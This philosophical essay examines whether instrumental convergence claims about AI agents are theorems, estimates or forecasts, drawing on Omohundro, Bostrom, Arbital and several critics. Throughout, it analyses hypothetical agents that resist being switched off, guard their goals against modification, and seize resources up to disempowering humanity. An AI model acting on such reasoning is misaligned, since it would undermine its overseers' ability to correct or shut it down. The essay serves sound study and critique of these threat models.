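# The logical status of instrumental convergence claims about agent designs

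## The thesis and the question about its status

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different goals would adopt some of the same means. An agent here is anything that chooses its actions to achieve a goal, such as a person, a company, or a sufficiently capable computer program. One agent might aim to prove theorems and another to manufacture paperclips, but both could use electricity, computers and time, and being switched off would hinder both. The thesis matters in the study of AI risk because it seems to allow predictions about a machine whose goals nobody knows. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro set it out in a 2008 paper, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave it its name and best-known wording in 2012. It is unclear what sort of claim the thesis is, and therefore what would count as evidence for it.

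### Goals, policies and expected utility

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a woman deciding whether to take an umbrella on a long walk. She would rather have her hands free, and takes the umbrella only because it will keep her dry if it rains. Being dry and comfortable is her final goal, meaning she values it for its own sake. Carrying the umbrella is an instrumental goal, which she pursues because it helps with the final one. If she learned that it would not rain, she would no longer want the umbrella but would still want to be dry.

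In the literature on AI, calling a goal "final" means only that an agent in fact pursues it for its own sake, however pointless it is. The term doesn't imply that the goal has intrinsic value, which philosophers also describe with the phrase "for its own sake" and which, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value*, has traditionally been central to ethics.

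A policy is a rule that fixes what an agent does in each situation, such as "take the umbrella if the sky is grey, and otherwise leave it". A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. Say that the walker gives 10 to being dry with free hands, 5 to being dry with an umbrella and 0 to being wet, and that the chance of rain is 60%. The expected utility of an act A is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes o, each weighted by its probability given the act:

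EU(A) = Σ P_A(o) × U(o)

Taking the umbrella gives her 5 whatever the weather. Leaving it gives 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4. So she should take it.

If the numbers are instead 8, 4 and 2, she ranks the three outcomes exactly as before, but taking the umbrella now scores 4 and leaving it scores 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so leaving it is the better choice. Whether a means such as an umbrella, money or survival is worth pursuing depends on how much the agent cares about each outcome, on the probabilities and on the alternatives.

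Expected utility theory is the prevailing account of instrumental rationality (choosing good means to one's ends), according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), a companion entry on the theory's rivals. It faces standing challenges from infinite values, goods that resist comparison, imprecise probabilities and risk aversion. It is a theory of how agents ought to choose, and it often fails to describe how people do choose.

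### Omohundro's drives

Omohundro (2007) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that an AI system with a harmless goal may still do harm. He thought that the economic theory of rational agents would describe machines much better than it describes people. The paper came out in conference proceedings in February 2008 and is usually dated to that year. When he presented it that March, his example was a robot that plays chess; the transcript was published as *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009).

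A robot's utility function counts the chess games it will win. If someone tries to unplug it, the robot compares its possible futures and finds that it wins no more games in those where it is off. Actions that keep it running therefore score higher, so it takes one, even though nobody programmed it to fear death. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro 2013) applies the same reasoning to resources. Extra computing power would improve the robot's play, and money would buy chess books and tutors. Since nothing in the utility function counts against theft, the robot could break into computers and rob banks to get them.

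Omohundro's robot is an unusual chess machine because it ranks futures of the world and has correct beliefs about what happens in them when someone cuts the power. An ordinary chess program ranks board positions, which contain no information about its power supply.

Omohundro's case for expecting advanced machines to maximise expected utility begins with circular preferences. An agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will drive round in circles, using up time and fuel without ever improving its position by its own standards. A family of economic theorems, which goes back to John von Neumann in the 1940s, shows more generally that an agent that does not act as if it maximised expected utility is open to losses of this kind. Evolution and market competition remove only the weaknesses that some rival is exploiting. Omohundro argued that a machine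 that can rewrite itself would look for all its weaknesses and repair them where doing so took few resources.

That last step is open to doubt. Bostrom (2012) pointed out in *The Superintelligent Will* that an agent with incoherent beliefs loses little if it never meets a clever bookmaker or declines to bet, and it may save itself a good deal of thinking. Tarsney (2025) is also sceptical. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, he adopts expected utility maximisation as a substantive assumption and does not claim that every well-optimised agent must satisfy it.

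Omohundro called the resulting tendencies "drives", which he defined as tendencies "which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". Because of the "unless" clause, an agent that leaves spare resources alone is not a counterexample if its designers gave it a utility function that penalises taking them. The definition therefore leaves open how hard a drive is to counteract and how often attempts would succeed.

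### Bostrom's formulation and the usual list

Bostrom accepted the idea but objected to the word "drive", which suggests an inner tug that willpower might resist. People feel no such tug towards filing a tax return, but people with quite different goals file one because trouble with the tax office would get in the way of most of those goals.

Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis is that several things would raise an agent's chances of achieving its goal "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", and that many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue them. Because the thesis covers a wide range of goals, it allows a prediction about an agent whose goal is unknown. The range of situations covers the agent's circumstances, including its technology, its rivals and the price of what it might acquire. Bostrom does not specify how wide either range is. He writes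 of "almost any" final goal in the sentence that introduces the thesis, but uses the weaker phrase "a wide range" in the thesis itself.

His list has five entries, with qualifications that later retellings tend to drop.

The first instrumental goal is self-preservation. An agent whose goal extends into the future can usually do more to achieve it if the agent continues to exist. For software, though, it is less clear what counts as continuing to exist, and a program that can copy itself has little reason to protect any particular copy.

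An agent has reason to preserve its goals (Bostrom calls this "goal-content integrity") because it judges any proposed change to them by the goals it has now. If a machine that wants more paperclips lets someone make it want fewer, the likely result is fewer paperclips. Bostrom considers goal preservation more basic than survival, but he gives exceptions. An agent whose trading partners can inspect its goals might adopt promise-keeping as a final goal to win their trust. An agent might also delete part of its utility function if the resources needed to store that part are worth more than the part is ever likely to be. Omohundro credits another exception to the researcher Carl Shulman: an agent might make itself value retaliation for its own sake and show this to its enemies to deter them.

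Cognitive improvement helps because better reasoning leads to better choices. It also takes resources, and an agent with a reliable adviser may not need it. Bostrom's example is the sea squirt larva, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain. Better technology, the fourth entry, produces more from the same inputs, but the agent has to weigh that gain against the effort of developing the technology and learning to use it.

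The last entry is resources: matter, energy, space and computing power. A modest goal may limit an agent's pursuit of these less than it seems to. Suppose an agent wants exactly 32 paperclips and has made them. It could still be slightly wrong about the count, and each check lowers the chance of error by a smaller amount without bringing it to zero. If checking uses up nothing the agent cares about, it has a reason to go on acquiring resources for more checks. But an agent may find expansion a waste of effort if it has no easy way to gather resources, or if it arrives after its competitors have taken everything.

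Much of the later literature groups these strategies under the heading of power, roughly the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes. Tarsney observes that a living agent has at least some power to pursue its goals, and that resources, information and intelligence increase that power.

### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence can go together with more or less any final goal. Intelligence therefore need not bring good values with it. If it did, instrumental convergence would not be very alarming. Bostrom pictures a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other, and a possible agent at nearly every point. There are small exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and a mind that strongly wanted to be stupid and could alter itself might not stay intelligent for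 long.

"Intelligence" here means skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. This narrow definition removes some objections. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pains in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to any pain on a future Tuesday. Parfit thought this preference was irrational. Bostrom takes no side, because the man could be an excellent planner either way.

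Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an article on a website that explained ideas in AI alignment, gives a more direct argument. If aliens offered people a fortune for every paperclip, people could work out how to make a great many without special difficulty. The reasoning is therefore possible, and a machine that wanted paperclips could do it without being paid. The strong form of the thesis adds that such a machine would need no peculiar defect to keep it on task. Anyone who believes that understanding what is right necessarily moves an agent to do it must reject some part of this, perhaps by denying that the paperclip maker really understands morality.

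The orthogonality thesis is a claim about which kinds of agent could exist, not about how common each kind is among possible designs or which kinds people will build. Bostrom warns in a footnote that the thesis does not imply that it would be easy in practice to give a superintelligent machine a chosen goal. He also remarks that a machine with a simple goal, such as calculating the digits of pi, would probably be easier to build than one with human values. This is an engineering judgement that the orthogonality thesis does not support.

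The two theses complement each other. If a highly intelligent machine might have any goal, its behaviour looks unpredictable. We could still predict some of it if we knew what its designers intended and that they had succeeded, or which human brain they had copied. Convergence lets us predict some of it without knowing either. But convergence alone is compatible with a happy outcome in which every sufficiently intelligent machine gathers resources and uses them to do good. If both theses hold, even a machine that cares only about the digits of pi has, in many situations, a reason to acquire unlimited resources and remove threats to itself. An argument that such machines will bring catastrophe needs further premises.

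### A theorem, an estimate or a forecast

The sentence "most possible agents would seek resources" can be offered as a theorem, an estimate or a forecast, and each needs different evidence. A theorem needs definitions of an agent and of seeking resources. It also needs a measure, which is a rule that gives weights to sets of goals or designs, because "most" has no meaning in an infinite set without one. After that, the only relevant evidence is a proof. An estimate is a judgment about what share of goals would make resource-seeking the best course in the world as it is, so it has to draw on physics, economics and a defensible way of sampling goals. A forecast concerns machines that people will actually build, so it needs evidence about developers' intentions, what their training methods produce and how the finished systems behave. The theorem could have a sound proof and the forecast still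 be false, because developers do not pick designs at random from the space of possible agents.

Omohundro moves between these in his own statements. The abstract of his paper forecasts drives that "will appear in sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design". Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, reduces the case for self-protection to a conditional: if your goal is to play good chess, and being off means playing none, then you should try to stay on. He reports that his nine-year-old nephew follows the logic easily and that audience members have stood up and angrily disputed it, though they may not have been disputing the conditional itself. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a hostile blog post, takes the paper to be about "AIs of the kind we already have", and a person can accept the conditional and still doubt that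 any existing chess program will resist being switched off. In Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founding figure in the study of AI alignment, instead described such claims as concerning a logical property of the space of possible designs.

This kind of confusion already exists about the orthogonality thesis. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports two small polls about what the thesis implies. In one, 14 of 16 respondents chose the answer that intelligence and goals have no relationship, or only an extremely weak one. In a differently worded version, 10 of 13 chose answers that limit the thesis to what is theoretically possible. The post's main complaint is that arguments that unfriendly AI is possible have almost no bearing on how likely it is. This complaint does not depend on the polls, which had tiny samples and,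 in the first case, an ambiguous question.

The problem affects instrumental convergence more. One possible agent that is both brilliant and devoted to paperclips is enough to refute the view that intelligence guarantees benevolence, but no single agent could establish a claim about most agents. Anyone who makes that claim has to specify which agents they are counting and how, and whether they have proved the result, estimated it or predicted it.

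## What makes a strategy convergent

Yudkowsky's article on Arbital defines a convergent strategy more exactly than Bostrom does. It divides all the policies an agent could follow into a class X, which some simple description picks out, and the rest, ¬X ("not X"). X is a convergent strategy if, for most goals, the policy that would achieve the goal best is in X.

Four machines could have four different goals: to make paperclips, to make diamonds, to keep a certain button pressed for as long as possible, and to fill a galaxy with happy people. Their best policies will differ in almost every detail, but all four machines have to move matter and energy, so their policies probably all belong to the class "transport matter and energy efficiently". The reasoning also works in reverse. An explorer who found metal pipes and superconducting cables on a distant planet could conclude that somebody had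 built them, without knowing what for, because builders with many different purposes would use them.

The description of a convergent strategy X has to be simple. Otherwise, anyone could define X as a list of the best policy for every goal and claim that all agents converge on it. A simple description can still be too broad to be informative. For example, the best policy for nearly every goal belongs to the class "do not begin by counting backwards from a million".

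The definition concerns best policies, so it fits capable agents better than weak ones. Arbital compares this to chess, where two very strong programs will probably find the same solution to a problem that humans can solve, while two weak programs may make different mistakes.

### Yudkowsky's semi-formal version

Arbital suggests a procedure for listing goals and counting them:

1. Write each goal's utility function as a computer program that takes a description of an outcome as its input.
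2. Choose a simple programming language, such as that of Turing machines (a standard mathematical model of a computer) or Python 2 without most of its libraries, and a simple way of writing its programs as strings of 0s and 1s.
3. Take every program between 20 and 1,000 bits long.
4. Throw out the intractable ones. A program stays only if a computer could evaluate it in a realistic time, and if a realistic amount of computing power could find policies that score well by it.
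5. Call X convergent if at least 90% of the remaining utility functions have their best findable policy in X, given what we believe about the universe.

Much of this is stipulation. Nothing in logic or physics requires Python 2 or a limit of 1,000 bits. The limit matters because each extra bit doubles the number of possible strings, so about half of them are exactly 1,000 bits long before the filtering. Another way of counting goals might give a different answer.

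The filter in step 4 is also a choice, but there is a reason for it. A utility function could scramble the description of an outcome, as a cipher would, and score the resulting string. An agent with this utility function could not tell a promising plan from a hopeless one, so it would have little use for planning. Arbital calls the 90% threshold arbitrary. A lower threshold would work for many purposes, and Tarsney remarks that even a 50% chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough to worry about.

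Which policies are best is a factual question that depends on what the universe contains and what an agent can do with it. Nobody could check the policies one by one, since there are more than 10^301 strings to begin with, so the procedure ends in a judgement. X qualifies if "in an intuitive sense it sure looks like" the 90% condition holds. The semi-formal version clarifies what a person who asserts convergence is estimating, but it doesn't supply new evidence for the estimate.

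### Useful is weaker than best

A strategy can serve almost every goal better than doing nothing and still fail to be convergent. For a strategy X to be convergent, there must be no policy outside X that serves most goals better. Arbital illustrates this with a traveller who wants to get to San Francisco. Buying a plane ticket for $20,000 would serve that goal better than staying at home, but it is not part of the traveller's best policy if someone else is selling a ticket for $400.

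This requirement defeats some reassuring arguments. Arbital's *You can't get more paperclips that way* considers the hope that a paperclip maximiser would keep people alive as trading partners, because the economic law of comparative advantage implies that both sides can gain from trade. Trade would yield some paperclips, but the machine would get more by taking the people apart and building better paperclip makers out of the material.

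The same requirement applies to arguments for alarm. Seizing the world's resources has to yield more paperclips than quiet trade, not just more than sitting idle, after allowing for the chance that the attempt fails. Arbital supposes that a superintelligent maximiser could make 10^55 paperclips by spreading as far as possible and converting all the matter it reached, and argues that such a machine will do something else only if it expects to get even more paperclips that way. This argument is about a machine that nobody opposes at the start, and the comparison is different for a machine that has rivals or people watching it.

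A critic can challenge the claim that a set of policies X is convergent by describing one policy outside X that seems better for most goals than any obvious policy in X. According to Arbital, people should then consider the claim very unlikely until somebody finds a better policy in X. They shouldn't conclude that the critic's policy is convergent, because an even better one may exist.

Broad strategies pass the test more easily than narrow ones. The only alternatives to "acquire resources" are policies that acquire none, and these are seldom best. The alternatives to "acquire resources by mining them with pickaxes" also include using drills and methods that nobody has thought of yet. Part of the reason is that if every policy in a class A also belongs to a larger class B, then every goal whose best policy is in A also has its best policy in B, so B's share of the goals can't be smaller than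 A's. But A's share can be smaller than B's, so good evidence that most goals favour acquiring resources is not yet evidence that most goals favour taking resources from people, which is a narrower class.

A convergent strategy is a pattern common to the best policies, but an agent will break the pattern whenever something else serves its goal better. A strong chess program usually looks as if it is protecting its pawns, but it will give one up when the sacrifice leads to checkmate. Similarly, a paperclip maximiser that generally gathers metal has no reason to tear down a working paperclip factory to get more.

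### Majorities and drives

Convergence concerns what most goals favour, so a single exception doesn't refute it. For example, someone who treasures a particular oak tree will not cut it down for wood. Arbital points out that most other utility functions this person might have had would favour cutting it down, but that this is irrelevant to what the person will do. For the same reason, if we already know an agent's goal and circumstances, we can work out what the goal recommends, and convergence adds nothing to the prediction.

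Nor does a convergent strategy have to correspond to anything in the agent's motivation. Arbital imagines someone who reasons that nobody can board a plane without a ticket, that everyone on board must therefore enjoy buying tickets, and that the passengers would probably like to buy another. Passengers buy tickets because they want to go somewhere. If an agent with utility function U follows the policy π that gives the highest expected utility, then the claim that X is convergent amounts to this, for most U:

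the π that maximises E[U | π] lies in X

U need not mention X. A paperclip maximiser gathers metal without valuing it for its own sake. If it did value metal that way, it might hoard the metal instead of making paperclips.

Some agents have separate drives. Arbital's example is human curiosity. Evolution gave people a liking for information itself, although information was useful to their ancestors mainly because it helped them survive and reproduce. Certain ways of developing AI might have a similar result. Observers often can't tell from a system's behaviour which kind of motivation it has. *InstrumentalEval*, a set of tests for language models, has six tasks based on the usual list of convergent strategies. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) points out that a high score does not establish that a model has a matching internal goal, or that the behaviour would persist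 in other contexts.

### Compared with what?

Bostrom wrote that convergent means would "increase the chances" of the agent achieving its goal. Philosophers say that an act "promotes" a goal if it helps to achieve it, and nearly all of them accept that an agent has an instrumental reason to do something only if doing it promotes one of the agent's goals. If promoting a goal means making it more likely to be achieved, there must be a baseline to compare against, and Sharadin (2024) argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that it is surprisingly hard to say what that baseline is.

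The baseline might be the agent's probability of success if it does nothing. Sharadin describes a job applicant, Artie, who will get a post at Princeton if he leaves the department alone and lose it if he does anything. Doing nothing is how Artie gets the job, but it cannot raise his chances above a baseline that already assumes he does nothing.

Perhaps the baseline is the probability of success if the agent does not perform the act. Suppose Artie will get a job if he writes to either the chair of the department or the dean, and he will write to the dean if he doesn't write to the chair. Writing to the chair guarantees him the job, but he would have been certain to get it anyway, so on this account writing to the chair does not promote his goal.

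The probability just before the act does no better. Artie has the job and wants tenure. There is an 88% chance that he will settle on publishing regularly, a 10% chance that he will publish sporadically and a 2% chance that he will never publish. His chances of tenure are 95%, 75% and 0.1% respectively, so before he decides they are

0.88 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.75 + 0.02 × 0.001 ≈ 0.911

If an academic seeking tenure decides to publish sporadically, his chances of getting it fall from 91% to 75%. Sporadic publication would then count as working against tenure, which Sharadin considers absurd.

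His remedy is to drop the fixed baseline and always name the alternative. For example, publishing sporadically promotes tenure when the alternative is never publishing, but not when the alternative is publishing regularly. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) also names the alternative, comparing two policies that start with different acts and then continue by the same rule.

A convergence claim can be less alarming once the alternative is stated. Sharadin gives the example of a man called Brett who, almost whatever he wants, has a reason to cook and eat people rather than cook and eat poison. That is no reason to avoid Brett unless he is likely to face that choice. Sharadin thinks the same is true of resources. Almost any goal gives an agent a reason to acquire extreme amounts of resources rather than none, but this is dangerous only if those are the agent's only options. A reason to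 acquire extreme rather than moderate amounts would be dangerous much more often, but many goals provide no such reason. A person who wants to buy a stick of gum at the corner shop right now is as likely to succeed with $1 as with $1 million, and a person who wants to belong to the middle class is better off without the million.

The argument depends less on the contrastive account than it appears to. If an extreme policy is better than every alternative, a rational agent will choose it, however we phrase the agent's reasons. Arbital's definition already includes the comparison, because it requires the best policy to lie in X. The objection depends mainly on the claim, illustrated by the gum example, that for many goals extra resources add nothing.

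Bostrom's example of a machine that keeps recounting its 32 paperclips is a reply to this claim, since spare resources might always make success slightly more certain. According to Arbital, an agent has a use for every joule of energy there is if, for every plan, there is a better plan that uses one more joule. The machine with the button seems to meet this condition. For any plan that keeps the button pressed with probability 0.999, there may be another that uses up one more star and reaches 0.9999. The gum buyer doesn't meet it, because gathering resources takes time and the buyer wants the gum now. The share of goals that resemble each case depends on how we count goals.

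Philosophers have also proposed a non-probabilistic account of promotion, on which an act promotes a goal if it makes the world match the goal more closely. Sharadin argues that this account helps Bostrom even less, because a world in which the buyer has an extra dollar is no closer to one in which the buyer has gum. But he adds that supporters of this account usually combine it with a probabilistic one, which brings back the problem of the baseline.

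Sharadin concedes more about open-ended goals, such as calculating as many digits of pi as possible. He is willing to suppose that an agent with such a goal would be better off having extreme resources than moderate ones, but he denies that it would therefore be better off pursuing them. Pursuing extreme resources is harder, and failing can leave the agent worse off than a failed attempt to get a moderate amount. He writes that he would happily possess many millions of dollars but would rather not pursue them.

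### From useful means to catastrophic pursuit

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow separates two claims in Bostrom's thesis. The "convergent instrumental value thesis" is that power, technology, resources and so on would probably be useful to a superintelligent agent. The "instrumental convergence thesis" is that it would probably be rational for the agent to pursue them. Bostrom presents the first as "implying" the second, but Gallow rejects the inference. He says that being a billionaire might well help him achieve his ends, but he is not at all likely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money, and he might fail anyway.

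People often say that an advanced AI system "will be incentivised" to gain power. Gallow warns that this could mean either that power would be useful to the system or that the system will pursue it. The first claim is fairly easy to defend, but speakers then use it to predict what the system will do. His counterexample is an agent whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk from the shop as soon as possible. If it stopped to improve its own mind or stockpile resources, the milk would arrive later.

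One response is that acquiring things will have much lower costs for a superintelligent agent than for a person. Gallow answers that a cost is something an agent does not want, so calling the costs low assumes something about the agent's desires. This answer is only partly convincing, because greater intelligence could reduce the hours and materials a project needs, and improve its odds of success, whatever the agent wanted. But we could not infer from the agent's intelligence how much it would mind giving up those hours and materials.

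Under Arbital's definition, the fact that resources are useful doesn't show that acquiring them is convergent. The best policy for a goal is the one that does best after accounting for everything it involves, so X is convergent only if the benefits of pursuing it outweigh the drawbacks for most goals.

Writers also use "convergent" in stronger and weaker senses. Gallow is willing to call an act convergent, in a weak sense, if an agent with unknown desires has a better than 1/n chance of choosing it from n options. With ten options, an 11% chance would be enough, whereas Arbital's threshold is 90% of goals. Gallow concludes that most items on Bostrom's list are not convergent even in the weak sense when the desires are random.

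Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, makes nearly the same division as Gallow and adds a stronger claim. He calls the claim about usefulness Goal Realization. Goal Pursuit is the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would likely pursue the useful things. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit adds that they would pursue them to a degree that would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity if they succeeded. Thorstad notes that several recent authors, including Leonard Dung and Adam Bales, state instrumental convergence as Goal Realization alone, although the argument that AI systems will seize power depends on Catastrophic Goal Pursuit.

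Thorstad writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but that this doesn't mean he would rob a bank tomorrow if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Goal Realization is about individual goals, while Goal Pursuit is about agents, which may have several goals. Inferring Goal Pursuit from Goal Realization therefore requires the premise that nothing else the agent cares about outweighs the gain.

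A utility function is supposed to cover everything that an agent values. Robbing a bank would serve some of what Thorstad values but damage the rest, so it is not part of his best policy. A defender of convergence can reply that few of the short programs on Arbital's list would assign any value to fairness or the rule of law. That may be true of the list, but developers do not build machines by drawing from it at random. Goal Pursuit also assumes that the machines they build will have goals and optimise for them. Thorstad mentions this as a separate difficulty but leaves it aside.

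Goal Pursuit does not specify how much power an agent will seek. Most people pursue money to some extent, but far fewer rob banks, and hardly anyone tries to rule the world. Thorstad attributes this partly to poor prospects of success and partly to most people finding world domination unappealing. "Seek enough power to disempower humanity for good" is a much narrower class of policies than "seek some power", and most goals could favour the broad class without favouring the narrow one. The missing premise is that seeking more power continues to benefit the agent on balance, up to the amount that would be catastrophic.

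A further premise has to connect the agent's gain in power with other people's loss of it. Tarsney describes friends ordering a pizza who are so deferential that any of them could have any topping just by suggesting it. Each has absolute power over the pizza, in his sense of being able to bring about any outcome, and nobody has lost power. He thinks this becomes impossible when people want different toppings and will not give way, because then one person can be sure of getting a topping only if the others cannot prevent it.

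## Which parts of the claim are logic, fact and probability

The claim that acquiring resources is a convergent strategy depends on four premises:

1. An agent with a goal takes the means that it judges best for that goal.
2. The world is such that the best means to many goals include acquiring resources.
3. Goals carry certain weights, which fix what "most goals" refers to.
4. The agent in question has a goal and optimises for it.

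Premise 1 is about what it means to pursue a goal. Premise 2 is about physics, economics and the agent's circumstances. Premise 3 is a choice of measure, and premise 4 is a claim about a particular system. Critics of convergence may be disputing any of the four, and evidence against one is often irrelevant to the others.

### Taking the best means

Kant gave a famous version of premise 1 in his *Fundamental Principles of the Metaphysic of Morals* (1785). He wrote that whoever wills an end also wills the indispensable means that are in his power, so far as reason decides his conduct. He called this analytic, meaning true because of the concepts involved. Willing an effect already involves thinking of oneself as bringing it about, which includes using the means.

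Whether a particular means will work is a separate question. Kant's example is bisecting a line by drawing two intersecting arcs from its ends. People have to learn from geometry that this works, and Kant called such propositions synthetic because they go beyond what the concepts contain. But if someone knows that this is the only reliable method and fully wills to bisect the line, it is analytic that they will to draw the arcs. People also have to learn that steel is useful for making paperclips, because they couldn't discover it by thinking about what it is to want paperclips.

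Taken literally, Kant's proposition makes it impossible to will an end and neglect the means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) calls this puzzling, because Kant also held that imperatives apply to a will that can disobey them. People do seem to neglect the means to their ends. The philosopher John Broome imagines sitting on the windowsill of a burning hotel. He intends to live and knows that the window is the only way out, but he sings happily until the flames arrive. One solution is to read Kant as saying that rationality requires us to will the means. Premise 1 is then part of a definition of rational agency, so no observation of a machine could refute it. If a machine neglected the means to its supposed goal, it would be irrational or would not have that goal, and the mistake would be to assume that it optimises.

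Kant's principle is still too weak to establish convergence, because it covers only indispensable means. Someone who intends to go to Alaska is not incoherent if they refuse to fly, since they may prefer to go by sea. Extra resources are seldom indispensable either, since a machine can make some paperclips with the wire it already has. The argument works only for an agent that takes whatever means does best, which is why so much of the literature assumes expected utility maximisation. It also depends on what "doing better" means, which raises Sharadin's puzzles about baselines.

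### Whether resources help

Premise 2 would be false in a world where gathering resources usually used up more than it returned, or where stronger rivals punished anyone who tried. According to Arbital, it is unlikely that a machine able to make 10^55 paperclips from the matter and energy within reach could make 10^60 by leaving it all alone. This is a reasonable judgement about physics as we know it. If physics turned out to allow unlimited computation with a fixed supply of energy, the judgement would fail for a machine whose only goal was to calculate digits of pi. Arbital acknowledges that special situations could reverse the result, and says that anyone whose safety plan relies on one should flag it as a key assumption.

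Kant had doubts about riches, knowledge and long life, which are close to three items on Bostrom's list: resources, cognitive improvement and survival. He thought riches might bring anxiety and envy, knowledge might reveal evils that we can't avoid, and a long life might be a long misery. But he was asking whether these goods would make a person happy, and he thought nobody could say definitely what happiness consists of. He concluded that experience supports only advice that works "on the average". He comes nearer to convergence when he discusses parents, who can't know what their children will want in later life and so have them taught skills that would serve all sorts of ends. Which skills would do so depends on the facts; riding a horse, for example, served many more purposes in 1785 than it does now.

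Premise 2 also involves the agent's situation. Gallow knows a natural way to spread probabilities over an agent's desires but none for spreading them over all the decisions it might face. Some of his results hold for every decision, and for the rest he has to stipulate a particular decision. Bostrom writes of "a wide range of situations" but doesn't say how to weight them. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that the situations relevant to the argument about danger are those in which an agent's acts would lead to existential catastrophe. The weighting therefore matters, because a strategy could be best in nearly all situations but not in those few.

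### Weights and optimisers

A measure is not true or false in the way that a claim about steel is. Arbital gives equal weight to every program that passes its filters. Tarsney allows any weights that meet three conditions. Swapping the utilities of two outcomes must not change how probable a utility function is. Every region of possible utility functions that has volume must have a probability above zero. The probability that the agent is indifferent between all outcomes must be zero, since such an agent has no goal. He justifies the conditions as a description of ignorance about what the agent wants.

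Nothing could refute Tarsney's conditions as mathematics. But someone who knows how a machine was trained has little reason to use them, because they already know something about its goals. Anyone who offers a measure as a description of the machines people build is making an empirical claim, which a survey of those machines could show to be wrong.

Premise 4 is empirical whenever it concerns an actual system. If a system followed fixed habits even when they defeated its supposed goal, that would be evidence against the premise. Arbital adds that a program will not see extra computing power as useful unless it understands that it is a program and achieves more when it runs on more hardware. But training could produce the same behaviour without that understanding, if programmers add hardware, the system does better, and training reinforces whatever the system did beforehand. Resource-seeking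 alone therefore doesn't establish premise 4. Whether highly capable agents must maximise utility is disputed.

Thorstad stresses that even a perfect optimiser may want more than one thing, and *Revisiting the shutdown problem* applies this point to survival. An agent that wants only to make coffee has a reason to prevent anyone from switching it off. If it also wants its owner to be able to switch it off, survival may be bad for its goals as a whole.

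### An unfinished calculation

Once someone has settled all four premises, the rest is mathematics. Let μ be the weights on goals, P the probabilities that connect policies with outcomes, and S the situation. For agents that optimise, the share of goals that favour a class of policies X is

share(X) = μ{U : the π that maximises E[U | π], given P and S, lies in X}

By Arbital's standard, X is convergent if this share is at least 0.9.

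Suppose an agent can either settle, which leads to outcome C, or gather, which lets it choose later between outcomes A and B. There are six ways to rank three outcomes without ties. Suppose each ranking has a weight of 1/6. The agent gathers unless C is its favourite, which is the case in two of the six rankings. The share of goals that favour gathering is therefore 4/6, or 67%, and no experiment could change this number.

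Different inputs change the 67% figure. If gathering gives access only to A, the agent gathers when it ranks A above C, and the share falls to 50%. If both outcomes are available but the two rankings with C on top have a combined weight of 60%, the share is 40%. And if the agent picks by tossing a coin, its goal has no influence on what it does. Someone who rejected 67% for any of these reasons would be disputing a premise rather than the arithmetic.

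For realistic goals and policies the calculation is far too long to carry out, so someone can accept all four premises and still doubt the conclusion. Similarly, the rules of chess settle whether White can force a win from the opening position, but nobody has worked it out, and people who expect a draw rely on partial analysis and the record of strong games. They are assigning a probability to something that is either necessarily true or necessarily false. Arbital's statement that "it sure looks like" 90% of goals favour X is an estimate of this kind. A proof would replace the estimate, and theorems about power-seeking provide one for simplified cases, under stated assumptions.

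A convergence claim involves three different probabilities: the weights on goals, the agent's expectations about its policies, and our confidence in a calculation that we haven't finished. They are easy to confuse. For example, being 60% sure that at least 90% of goals favour gathering resources is not the same as believing that 60% of goals do.

### Yudkowsky's "logical property"

Yudkowsky writes on Arbital that a convergence claim is about "a logical property of the larger design space of possible agents", and he contrasts this with a prediction about any particular research laboratory.

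Observing the machines that developers build can't establish the share of possible goals that gathering resources would help achieve. That share would stay the same even if every developer built only machines that gathered few resources. A single machine that hoarded resources wouldn't confirm that the share is high either, because developers might have given it an unusual goal or trained it to hoard.

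Instrumental convergence depends on what the universe contains, so it is not a purely logical property. Yudkowsky's definition begins from our beliefs about the universe, and when he discusses resources he restricts the claim to the universe's "most subjectively probable background states". He also has to choose a programming language, a range of program lengths and a threshold. The logical part of the claim is the conditional that if the world is as P describes and goals have the weights μ, then at least 90% of them favour X in situation S. To conclude that most goals favour X, we also need evidence that the world is as P describes and a reason to care about those weights.

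The phrase "design space" introduces another assumption, because the definition counts utility functions, not designs. Arbital nevertheless concludes that most imaginable agent designs would by default pursue a strategy in X. Suppose that 90% of goals favour X, but that only 10% of designs, on some way of counting them, optimise for a goal at all. The argument would then cover only 9% of designs. Yudkowsky could fairly reply that he is counting agents, and that a design without a goal is not an agent. But this makes premise 4 true by definition within the space, and we then have to find out whether a given machine belongs there.

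The description is useful for correcting people who mistake the claim for a forecast, but facts about the world could still count against convergence.

### All, some, most and normally

People often state the thesis without a quantifier, as in "intelligent agents seek resources". If this means all intelligent agents, it is false. Gallow gives several counterexamples besides the agent that fetches milk. An agent whose only goal is its own destruction, with the means at hand, has no reason to preserve itself. Another agent wants only to press the left of two buttons as often as possible. Pressing it makes the agent want to press the right button instead, and pressing that one reverses the change, so the agent can't pursue its current goal without changing it.

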